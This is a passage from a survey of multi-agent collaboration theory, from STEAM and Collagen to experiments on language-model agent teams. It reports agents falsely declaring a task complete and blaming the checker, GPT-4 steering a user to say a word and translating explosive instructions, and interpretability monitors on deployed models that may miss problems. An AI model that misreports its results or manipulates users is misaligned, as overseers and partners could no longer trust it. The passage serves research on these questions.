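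This is closer to the theory than it may seem, because a joint persistent goal commits agents to reaching mutual belief, not to sending messages. But it makes silence harder to interpret. A pilot who hears nothing may conclude that nothing has changed, when a teammate saw the tank and wrongly assumed the pilot had seen it too.

Tambe tested the rule against a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that communicated only when the stakes were high. The cautious team completed its missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM, or more. With more than six helicopters in the attack missions, its simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. It succeeded on a transport mission with only one or two messages, fewer than STEAM used, but performed badly when some helicopters arrived late. Selective communication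 worked better than either extreme, though the transport result suggests that STEAM still sent more messages than it needed.

Tambe also counted how many of the rules carried over to new tasks:

| | Attack helicopters | Transport helicopters | RoboCup simulated football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest team | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Rules per agent | 1,575 | 1,333 | 454 |
| STEAM rules among them | 283 | 283 | 110 |
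| Share of STEAM reused | First use | 100% | 38% |

The transport team needed no new coordination rules. The football players used far fewer of the existing rules. They couldn't recognise when a teammate had failed, for instance by missing a pass, so they couldn't use the rules for repairing a plan.

STEAM addressed all nine listed failures, although in two of them it could only send the survivors home. The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises and got favourable reviews from expert pilots. The football team easily beat the winner of a preliminary RoboCup contest in 1996. That win is weak evidence for the theory, because football also depends on individual skill and Tambe didn't test the same players without STEAM.

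STEAM leaves out two parts of the theories. Grosz and Kraus derive helpful messages from an intention that the team succeed, whereas in STEAM the designer lists which activities need which information. For example, a pilot who reports a tank also gives its position because the next activity, evading the tank, requires it. STEAM's agents also can't negotiate. A pilot who disagrees with the leader's choice still conforms to it, and so is in effect the compliant apprentice of Grosz and Sidner's 1986 model.

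### Collagen and the trip to San Francisco

A system that works with people has to follow what they are trying to do. Charles Rich and Candace Sidner, Grosz's co-author on the original SharedPlans theory, built a general component for this purpose called Collagen. *COLLAGEN* (Rich and Sidner, 1998) describes an agent that uses it to help people plan air travel. The user and the agent share a screen with a map, a timeline and buttons for the airlines. Each has a cursor and can see what the other does.

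Collagen represents the state of their collaboration in three main structures:

- The plan tree is an approximate version of a partial SharedPlan. It alternates between actions and the recipes chosen for them, with slots for who does each action and for details such as the route.
- The focus stack, as in the 1986 model of discourse, holds the segments still in progress.
- The history list holds the top-level segments that are finished or abandoned.

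Collagen also draws on a separate recipe library, which the designer writes in advance. The travel agent's library has eight recipes.

When the user says or does something, Collagen checks whether it directly achieves the current purpose, is a step in a recipe for that purpose, or settles which recipe to use, who will act, or some missing detail. If none of these applies, Collagen treats the event as an interruption and starts a new segment. This procedure reimplements Lochbaum's recipe-graph algorithm, and it searches only the current recipe or the known recipes for the current purpose. Rich and Sidner, like Lochbaum, rely on people to make their intentions easy to follow.

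Collagen also runs the same reasoning in reverse to list what the agent or the user could usefully do next. The agent chooses from this list, and the user gets a menu of possible remarks drawn from it, so Collagen doesn't need to interpret English.

In the session that Rich and Sidner logged, a sales representative has to visit Dallas, Denver and San Francisco and be back in Boston by five on Friday for a piano recital. The log includes these events:

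| Events | What happens | How it fits the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user proposes scheduling a trip, and the agent says "Ok" | They now have a joint goal |
| 3–8 | The user clicks on five cities in order, then says "Ok" | The clicks settle a missing detail, the route |
| 9–10 | The agent asks how to schedule the trip, and the user chooses to work backward from the last flight | The answer settles the recipe |
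| 11–16 | The agent suggests starting with the flight from San Francisco to Boston, and the user sets the times | This is the first step of the recipe |
| 36 | The user asks for American Airlines only, which leaves no possible itineraries | The user is working on another detail, the airlines |
| 37–39 | The agent proposes adding United, the user agrees, and the agent clicks the button | This leaves four itineraries |

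The agent proposed United after searching the flight database for an airline that would help, a search the user couldn't easily have done. This proposal was the only contribution in the session that needed code written specially for the travel agent, about a page of it. The others followed from general principles, such as asking for a recipe when the current goal doesn't have one.

Because the log is organised by purpose, the user can also return to an earlier decision or reuse part of the work. In another session, the user considers leaving from Oakland instead of San Francisco. She changes the route and asks the agent to replay her choices for the flight from Dallas to Boston. An ordinary undo button couldn't do this because it records only the order of the clicks.

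Collagen omits much of the detail in the SharedPlans definitions. It doesn't reason explicitly about intentions that a partner succeed. It can represent proposals and acceptances, but it can't negotiate. It also doesn't specify when an agent should stop planning and act, because Rich and Sidner knew of no generally accepted theory of this.

They had little evidence that the agent helped people. Before adding it, they watched seven visitors and staff members use the travel program alone. A typical session took about 15 minutes and 150 mouse clicks, and people often got stuck or lost track of what they had tried. In 1998 they were still planning a study to compare the program with and without the agent. The logged session shows that an approximate SharedPlan can produce sensible behaviour on a real screen, but it does not show that users would work faster with the agent or prefer to have it.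 Other researchers found the software useful. Rich, Lesh and colleagues (2002) describe a tutoring agent built on Collagen that diagnoses a student's wrong actions and explains why a step is necessary.

An earlier system handled some of the negotiation that Collagen and STEAM left out. Chu-Carroll and Carberry's *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* (1994) describes a prototype for advising university students. The prototype evaluates each addition that the student proposes to their shared plan, and if it disagrees, it starts a subdialogue to change the proposal. It can also question the beliefs behind a proposal. However, its input and output are logical formulas, so a student couldn't have talked to it directly.

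### TRIPS and collaborative problem solving

James Allen, George Ferguson and others at the University of Rochester followed TRAINS, the rail-planning system, with TRIPS. Allen and Ferguson (2002) describe a version in which a person and the system plan the evacuation of a fictitious island. They placed a problem-solving layer that doesn't depend on the subject between the part that manages the conversation and the part that reasons about routes and vehicles.

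This layer reflects Blaylock and Allen's (2005) criticism that plan-based models typically cover either talk about making a plan, as Grosz and Sidner's does, or talk about carrying one out, but not both. Most also assume that the agents already have a goal. Kate and Dan might instead begin by discussing whether to cook, then choose a menu, start work, and return to the menu when the lasagna burns. Blaylock (2002), in *Managing Communicative Intentions in Dialogue Using a Collaborative Problem-Solving Model*, writes that most earlier programs for recognising intentions could handle only master-slave collaboration.

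In the Rochester model, the partners share a problem-solving state made up mainly of goals and plans. In *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson (2003) define the intention behind an utterance as an attempt to change this state. "Let's make a dessert" is an attempt to adopt a goal, and "How about custard?" is an attempt to settle how to achieve it. This definition gives programmers a fairly direct way to represent the purpose of an utterance. It is less informative about what each partner must believe and intend after the change, which SharedPlans describes in most detail.

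Experience with planning systems also persuaded the Rochester researchers that a system needs more than good planning to be a good collaborator. Ferguson and Allen (2007) observe that once a system and a user have a plan, somebody has to carry it out, deal with problems along the way, and often learn something new to solve them. They conclude that a collaborative assistant needs all these abilities together. This is a much larger job than the one Collagen took on, and Ferguson and Allen (2011) were still setting out a model of how agents that can only act individually can plan and act jointly.

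### Why data-driven systems took over

The theories met their supporters' hopes in one respect, because the systems built on them could recover from failures that nobody had listed in advance, and people could inspect the reasons for the systems' actions. A GRATE* record shows who agreed to do what and when, and Collagen's log shows which purpose each click served.

The theories made coordination reusable, but someone still had to write down the task first, and coordination wasn't the part that took the most work. Rich and Sidner estimated that their eight recipes were about half of what the travel program needed, even though the program did only one thing. In STEAM's attack helicopters, less than a fifth of the rules were general rules about teamwork. Most of the rest was specialist knowledge about flying and fighting, which experts had to explain and programmers had to encode.

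The other obstacle was language, which Collagen avoided with menus and Chu-Carroll and Carberry's system avoided by working with formulas. But people who phone an airline or message a bank expect to use their own words, and they phrase the same request in hundreds of ways.

The "intent + slot" systems that replaced this work sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as booking a table, and fill slots such as the date, time and number of people. Developers can train them on labelled conversations. One widely used collection, MultiWOZ, covers several kinds of task and consists of conversations in which a person played the part of the system. Labelling is laborious too, but it doesn't require anyone to define a recipe or a mutual belief. A shared collection also lets researchers compare systems by their scores, whereas GRATE*, STEAM and Collagen each ran in their own setting,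 with their own measures or none.

The change also suited the market. Booking a table is much like the railway information requests that the early plan-based systems handled, and it does not require a full SharedPlan.

### Cohen and Galescu's planning-based system

Philip Cohen, who developed the theory of joint persistent goals with Levesque, argued that this approach would not extend to real collaboration. In a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), he proposed using a neural network to translate what people say into logical form and a planner to reason about it.

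Slots hold values, but partners also need to represent much that isn't a value, such as Dan's belief that Kate knows where the pan is. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) points out that a simple database can't represent such a belief because it has no place for a fact that the user knows and the system doesn't. Without such beliefs, a system has no principled way to decide whom to ask.

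The same paper stresses that a planner can explain what it says. It chooses each remark for a purpose, so it can answer "why did you say that?" by looking up that purpose. The paper also suggests a compromise with data-driven methods. A planner that can both produce and interpret remarks could play both sides of a conversation, and developers could train a data-driven system on the resulting dialogues.

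Cohen and Lucian Galescu described Eva, a working system, in *A Planning-Based Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System* (2023). Eva infers what a user is trying to do, looks for obstacles, and plans ways around them. Like OSCAR, it plans its remarks the same way it plans its other actions. It also follows Cohen and Levesque's rules on when an agent may give up a goal. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (2023), a survey of the move to neural methods, cites the paper on Eva.

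Eva's explanations have an advantage over reasons made up afterwards because they come from the plan that produced the remark. But if a designer has left out a condition, as in Pollack's example of the system manager who can read every file, the plan will be flawed, and the system will accurately report its reason for a bad suggestion. A neural parser reduces the work of understanding language, but someone still has to specify what each action requires and achieves.

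## Can attributed intentions specify and verify an artificial agent?

Eva can report the plan behind a remark because Cohen and Galescu gave it explicit plans. With most programs, an outside observer has to attribute the beliefs and intentions, and people do this for different purposes. A theory of intention can serve as a design specification for what an agent must be able to do, as a component that the agent runs, or as a standard for checking the agent's behavior, whatever its internal structure. Singh intended a theory of groups to be used from outside in this way, "about agents rather than by them".

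Grosz and Kraus meant their formulas as a design specification, not as input for a theorem prover, and they left open whether their axioms are sound (prove only what is true under the intended meaning) and complete (prove everything that is true under it). Designers do not need these results, because they use the formulas as a list of what to build. But an agent that reasoned from unsound axioms could reach false conclusions about its partner, and a checker that used incomplete axioms might be unable to prove that an agent meets its specification even when it does.

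Grosz and Kraus cite Jennings's work as an example of a similar specification in use. Jennings stated the rules of joint responsibility in modal logic and used them to develop the if-then rules that the program runs, which omit beliefs about beliefs. Collagen's plan tree and STEAM's team state run as program components, but they are also approximations. A closer fit requires dealing with mutual belief, the assumption that agents draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and the question of what in a program counts as an intention.

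### Mutual belief when messages can get lost

SharedPlans and joint persistent goals both require mutual belief, and Singh had objected that agents can't establish it if their messages might not arrive. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove a similar result for common knowledge. They start from a known puzzle, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals will defeat an enemy if they attack together, but will lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

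No number of messages is enough, by this argument:

1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so they can't attack together.
2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages can never guarantee a joint attack, but that *k* + 1 can.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't.
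4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *k* would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

If E φ means that everyone knows φ, common knowledge of φ is the weakest condition *X* such that:

*X* ⇔ E(φ ∧ *X*)

When a group has common knowledge of φ, everyone knows φ and also knows that they are in this state, much as in the looping data structure for mutual belief. Each message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can fail arbitrarily, a group has common knowledge of a fact only if it would have had that knowledge without receiving any messages. The group also can't reach common knowledge if a message takes either no time or ε seconds and the sender can't tell which, because each further level takes another ε seconds.

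Most tasks don't need so much. Halpern and Moses define weaker states that agents can reach:

| State | What it requires | When agents can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Everyone comes to know at the same moment | They share an exact clock and messages arrive within a known delay |
| ε-common knowledge | Everyone comes to know within ε seconds of the others | A broadcast reaches everyone within a known window |
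| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone knows at some point | Messages always arrive, however late |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Everyone knows when their own clock shows a set time | Clocks differ by a known amount and messages arrive within a known delay |

To meet for dinner at eight, people need at most timestamped common knowledge. Such weaker forms of common knowledge help when messages are slow, but not when they may be lost. If the messenger between two generals may disappear, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will ever attack.

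The generals can still settle for a high probability of attacking together. In a hypothetical example, A sends five messengers, each with an independent 0.9 chance of getting through, and then attacks. B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, this probability is often hard to characterise in the situations the puzzle represents. The failures may share a cause, as when a dead phone battery stops all five texts from arriving.

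Agents can also assume mutual belief by default, as Grosz and Sidner's rules allow. The theorem is about knowledge, which can't be false, but the plan definitions require only belief. Kate could treat the dinner time as mutually believed as soon as she texts it, and Dan as soon as he reads it. If the text takes a minute to arrive, she is wrong during that minute. Halpern and Moses consider such an assumption safe when nothing the agents ever observe could contradict it.

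A designer can treat "establish mutual belief" as an instruction to run a suitable procedure, but a checker has to be more careful. Requiring common knowledge would fail nearly every team that relies on messages, while accepting Kate's default belief as enough would pass her plan even though Dan's phone was off. The checker's standard has to specify how much agreement a task needs, and by when.

### Agents that draw every conclusion

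Ramsay objected in 1991 that the usual logics of belief treat people as believing everything that follows from their beliefs. Halpern and Moses's account of knowledge has the same feature. In their account, a computer knows whatever is true in every situation it can't tell apart from the present one. A program that stores a large number therefore "knows" the number's prime factors, even if it has no practical way to find them.

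*Pro-attitudes* describes the same problem for goals. Someone who has the goal of going to the dentist, which necessarily hurts, would also have the goal of being hurt. A designer who took the logic of SharedPlans literally would have to deal with this problem, because Grosz and Kraus interpret intentions using possible worlds, the approach that causes it. If Kate's using all the mushrooms implies that Dan has none, then by intending to use them all she would also intend that he have none.

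For some purposes, it is harmless to assume that an agent draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Halpern and Moses attribute knowledge to computers to analyse protocols. If even such an agent couldn't know something, no real program could, so the assumption makes their proof about the generals stronger.

For other purposes, one can change the logic. In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan argue for syntactic logics, which represent a belief as a particular formula that the agent has. The user worried about the mail file can then believe that Tom is the system manager and that permissions don't bind system managers, without believing that Tom can read the file.

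This describes real agents better, but it makes the standard more lenient. An agent that never draws obvious conclusions would meet every rule about what it believes. A useful standard would also list the inferences that an agent's partner can expect it to make. Kate ought to notice that two dishes need the same pan, but nobody would blame her for missing a conflict that takes twenty steps to derive.

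### What in a program counts as an intention

Agents built by different companies need a common language. FIPA, one of the standards of the 1990s, defined messages in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. Under such a rule, an agent may send "inform φ" only if it believes φ. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, points out that checking an agent against such a rule is ordinary program verification, which means proving that the program meets the condition whenever it sends the message. But nobody knew how to attribute these beliefs and intentions to programs; a variable called "goal", for example, might function as an intention or have no effect on the program's behavior.

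Wooldridge's solution is to use knowledge, which one can define by a program's states. The local state of a program is its current position in the code together with the contents of its memory. For an agent *i* when the whole system is in state *g*:

K*ᵢ*φ holds in *g* ⇔ φ holds in every state *g*′ in which *i* has the same local state as in *g*

Suppose Kate's kitchen agent reports that the oven is free. It has followed the rule if the oven is free in every state where the agent has the same position and memory. If a broken sensor could leave the memory unchanged while the oven is in use, the agent doesn't know that the oven is free and shouldn't send the message.

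The language also covers promises. An agent that sends commit(α, φ) must know that it will do α before φ becomes true. One that sends refrain(α, φ) must know that it won't do α until φ is true. Neither rule refers to intentions, because the agent's code has to guarantee the promise.

This gives a checker something exact to test, but it also counts an honest mistake as a violation, so few cooks could safely promise lasagna by eight. The language avoids the generals' problem by stipulating that a sender waits until the recipient has received the message. Wooldridge offers the language as a proof of concept. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) still say that giving such languages a satisfactory meaning is extremely difficult, and they define the messages for one agent programming language instead of for agents in general.

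### Checking promises instead of minds

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that definitions based on beliefs and intentions are unsuitable for most applications with many agents. The agents are autonomous and differ in how they work, so nobody can determine their mental states in a uniform way. Singh instead treats a message as creating a public commitment. If Dan tells Kate that the lasagna will be ready at eight, he is committed to her, and anyone can check at eight whether it is ready.

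This works for any agent, including one whose code is secret. It also suits a contractor such as Tony, who owes Dan only noodles, but it suits partners less well. If Dan leaves for the cinema at seven, he breaks no commitment until eight. If he takes the pan that Kate needs, he breaks no commitment unless they made one about the pan. A designer can add commitments to report trouble and to leave shared equipment alone, but someone has to anticipate each case. Grosz and Kraus introduced intentions about a partner's success partly to avoid this.

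### Checking agents with explicit beliefs and intentions

Other researchers look inside the agent, but only when its programmers have labelled its beliefs and intentions. They use model checking, in which a program explores the states that a finite system can reach and tests whether a rule always holds. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) apply this to communication languages, using a version of the agent language MABLE in which designers can state what must be true before and after each kind of message. Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* describes a language with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, built on Java classes designed for model checking.

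With such a language, a designer could check a rule like the one that joint persistent goals impose:

□(Dropped(*D*, dinner) ⇒ ◇Sent(*D*, *K*, "dinner is off"))

The checker tests whether Dan's agent, whenever it has dropped the dinner, later sends Kate's agent a message about it. If the program lets Dan go to his film even though his agent never sent the message, the checker can find the steps that lead there. The number of states limits the method. Two agents with ten yes-or-no facts each have about a million combinations (2²⁰), and with thirty facts each they have about 10¹⁸.

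A model checker can also test whether the items on an agent's list of "intentions" do what intentions do. It can search for cases in which the agent holds two items that it believes conflict, never looks for a means to an item, or gives up on one after a single failure. If it finds no such cases, the objection that labelling the items "intentions" doesn't make them intentions has little force for someone building an agent.

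### Intention as a reason for acting

A neural network has no such list. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts classic agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with language models, whose knowledge is implicit in billions of numerical weights. A classic knowledge base stores a fact when a user enters it. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use that fact for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next user doesn't benefit. Programmers can give a model a written memory or a to-do list that a checker can read, but the list shows what the agent will do only to the extent that the model follows it.

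*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without having to find such a list. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing the outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car too. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also handles the dentist case. If your tooth were going to hurt whatever you did, staying at home still wouldn't be as good as going, so you don't intend the pain.

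In the formal version, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ is an alternative policy, and *U* is utility. For a set of outcomes *Y* in a set of circumstances *W*:

𝔼[*U* under π] ≤ 𝔼[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed in *W* as it would be under π]

The right side is the reward the agent could expect from the alternative if the outcomes happened anyway. *Y* and *W* must contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects and lucky accidents. In one example, an algorithm recommends videos to a user who is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and who always watches addictive content. Recommending addictive content gives the algorithm a reward of 1, while always recommending comedy gives 0.5 on average. If the user were sure to watch even when in the mood for drama, comedy would also give 1. The algorithm therefore recommends addictive content intending to get the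 user to watch. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm gets the same reward, but it didn't intend the user to fall asleep because it had no influence over that.

We can even use the definition to test for something like intention-that. Suppose Dan leaves the big pan for Kate, and we want to know whether he does so to let her make the appetizer. We could guarantee her a second pan. If he then takes the big one, he had been leaving it so that she could cook. If he still leaves it, he may have another reason, such as the pan's weight.

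Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and they distinguish it from intention for the future, which is what theories of collaboration mostly need. At five o'clock Kate intends to make an appetizer at seven, but she hasn't yet done anything whose reason we could test. Their model has only one decision, though this can be the choice of a whole policy, and they argue that choosing a policy commits the agent to its later actions. This commitment is weak, because a policy can include abandoning the dinner as soon as a better option comes up.

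It is hard to examine what a network expects its actions to cause, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which one guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it had intended to get the coin.

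Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its circumstances and deviates from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. It is unclear whether language models are close enough to such an agent for the result to apply. When the researchers told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". This is what one would expect if it intended to make the user say "banana".

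In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies, oddly, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or shifted it from being helpful to being harmless. In either case, the sentence changed more than the outcome. An experimenter can move the coin in a game without changing anything else, but the usual way to guarantee an outcome with a language model is to tell the model about it, which can affect its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

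*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on intention with an "intention quotient" from 0 to 1 for how close an agent's policy is to achieving or avoiding a goal. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a legal definition, under which someone acts with an intention if they want an outcome, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that an agent that learns from rewards and never plans could plausibly meet this definition, but concedes that this may stretch the word "belief". Attributing intentions to such an agent would also separate intention from means-ends reasoning, which Grosz and Kraus make part of intending to act.

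*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system. An outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This may help decide whom to blame, but it doesn't help a partner predict what the finished agent will do when their plans conflict.

### What proofs and internal readings can add

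Formal proofs can still cover the ordinary code around a language model. A designer might prove that the program never discards a message about a failed task, or never spends money without a recorded agreement from every partner. Some of the reporting and contracting rules would then be enforceable. But these proofs don't cover what the model writes. They could guarantee that the message "I'll have it done by eight" arrives, but not that the model will do the work. To prove that the model intends its partner to succeed, someone would first have to define that intention in terms of the network's weights and activity, which is a harder form of Wooldridge's problem.

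Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

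If a monitor's output suggested that an agent was about to abandon a task without telling its partner, that would be a good reason to pause the agent and investigate. The absence of a warning would be much weaker evidence that the agent will report its failures, because the monitor might have missed something. Even an accurate reading describes the agent at only one moment. Because an intention has to last, a checker would still need to see whether the agent keeps to the task, turns down plans that conflict with it, and tries again when something goes wrong.

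## How far language-model agents meet the conditions for a shared plan

The SharedPlans definitions can serve as a checklist for observing agents. Partners should agree on a recipe, mutually believe what the plan requires, know who does each part, and be committed to one another's success. In later theories, partners should also report failures and revise the plan together.

Agents based on language models can easily write a sentence such as "I'll make the lasagna, you make the appetizer," which fits the condition that the partners assign the parts. To find out whether the agent intends to do its part, an observer has to see what it does next. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure this indirectly, by whether the joint task succeeds.

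### Agreeing on a recipe

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents each had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible, but their code usually overlapped. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on its own copy of the software, but the two could message each other at any time. The experimenters then merged the copies and tested both features.

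Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. For most models, communicating reduced clashes between the agents' edits, but pairs that could talk didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Clashes occurred in 29.4% of cases where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other cases.

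One failed pair had agreed exactly which lines of code each would edit, but had never discussed the values of the program's parameters. The checklist predicts this failure, because a recipe includes constraints as well as actions, and these agents had settled only the actions. It is as if Kate and Dan had agreed who would use the pan and when, but not how many guests were coming.

Agreeing is harder when each partner knows something the other doesn't. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two agents choose a menu when each knew only part of what was in the kitchen and what the guests liked. With the facts given as numbers, pairs running on GPT-5.1 scored 95.6% of the best possible score, almost as high as a single agent with all the information (96.7%). When the guests' tastes were described incompletely in ordinary language, the pairs scored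 56.0% and the single agent 90.7%.

In a harder task, a leader and two workers divided up jobs that drew on private and shared resources. Wang and colleagues also tested a team whose members all had the full information, which separates the difficulty of sharing facts from the effect of discussion. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result, for agents without mathematical tools:

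| Model | Team with divided information | One agent with all the information | Team with all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

Every team did better when its members didn't have to pool their information. The difference was 15 points for GPT-5.1 and 34 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Teams with full information also did better than single agents with full information, and Wang and colleagues found cases where discussion led agents to correct mistakes. But the single agent had only one round to decide, so some of the teams' advantage may come from having more attempts.

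### Mutual belief

Grosz and Sidner's default rules allow partners to assume mutual belief once one has said something and the other hasn't objected. Language-model agents often break this assumption. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and found that in 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it weren't. For example, one agent announced where it would insert code, and its partner had the message but wrote its own part as though that code wouldn't exist.

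Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, though they didn't test this. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, and an agent working on a separate copy can't check its partner's edits.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tried to measure shared belief more directly. Two simulated robots tidied a house, and each started in a different room and knew only about objects it had seen. The experimenters compared robots that couldn't talk, robots that used up a step whenever they sent a message, and robots that could send messages for free. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 80 tasks:

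| | Tasks completed | Decisions where both chose the same action on the same object | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Messages that cost a step | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicated effort, but the robots completed fewer tasks. When each message used up a step, success also fell for the two other models tested, by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large.

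The silent robots did best, which the checklist doesn't predict. They had no way to agree on anything, and they duplicated each other's work almost constantly. But one of the two robots could do everything the other could, as well as several other actions, such as cleaning and filling things, so in principle it could often have done the whole job alone. A shared plan matters less when one partner's effort is enough and wasted effort does little harm.

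To measure belief, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür gave each robot a set *B*, containing every object it had seen or its partner had mentioned. The overlap between the two sets is:

|*B*₀ ∩ *B*₁| / |*B*₀ ∪ *B*₁|

The experimenters compared this figure with the overlap between the objects each robot had actually seen. If talking aligned the robots' beliefs, the first figure would be higher. When sending a message used up a step, it was 0.15 lower. About two-thirds of the objects mentioned were ones that neither robot had seen. When the experimenters left these out, the first figure was 0.19 higher. Accurate messages would therefore have brought the robots' beliefs about the house closer together, but the invented objects outweighed this gain.

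Part of this result follows from how the measure is defined. When a robot mentions an object that neither robot has seen, the measure adds it to the hearer's beliefs but not to the speaker's, so the two sets diverge. The robots may have agreed about the object and both been wrong. The measure also covers only what each robot believes about the house, not what it believes about its partner's beliefs.

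In one episode, the two robots came to share the belief that they had finished a task when they had achieved none of it. Agents in this state can fully meet the condition of mutual belief, because the theory allows the beliefs in a plan to be false. A designer who checks only that agents agree will therefore miss shared false beliefs.

### Repairing misunderstandings and revising the plan

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) adapted four tasks from research on human conversation and gave each to 100 pairs of agents running GPT-4o, another 2024 model. They analysed what went wrong, then gave 50 new pairs on each task extra instructions to question their assumptions, describe things precisely, act on all feedback and change strategy after two failures.

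| Task | Success | Success with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent describes four abstract figures and the other puts them in order | 34% | 46% |
| The agents copy a pattern, one placing Xs and the other Os | 73% | 80% |
| Each sees a different version of a scene, and they find the differences | 80% | 88% |
| One sees a map and directs the other past obstacles | 55% | 68% |
| All four | 60.5% | 70.5% |

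The improvement was statistically significant overall, but not on any single task. The first task resembles the experiments behind Heeman and Hirst's model. In related studies, people succeeded 78% to 96% of the time, although the tasks weren't identical.

Some pairs never established what a description referred to. In the scene task, an agent told its partner that the remaining differences were "some items near the towel", which didn't identify any of them. More often, the agents lost track of whether they had succeeded. When one pair was copying a pattern, the checking tool returned a message that one square was still wrong, but both agents declared that the patterns matched perfectly and blamed the tool.

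Agents also stuck to plans that had failed. In the task with abstract figures, one submitted the order C-B-E-F and learned that two figures were wrong. It tried another order, which also had two wrong, and then submitted C-B-E-F again. Errors in which agents ignored feedback appeared in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because failed conversations ran to the limit of 30 turns, which gave agents more chances to make such errors. GPT-4o also labelled these errors.

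Grosz and Hunsberger's rule lets only a group decision change a shared plan, which restrains agents that are too ready to change it on their own. The agents in PARLEY had a more basic problem, since intention is supposed to guide replanning even when someone works alone. Hernandez and Wilson also saw agents give up a correct view as soon as a partner disagreed. A group decision reached this way satisfies the rule but ignores what one partner knew.

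### Assigned parts and responsibility for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that had a clear division of labour. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach the first goal. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to favour.

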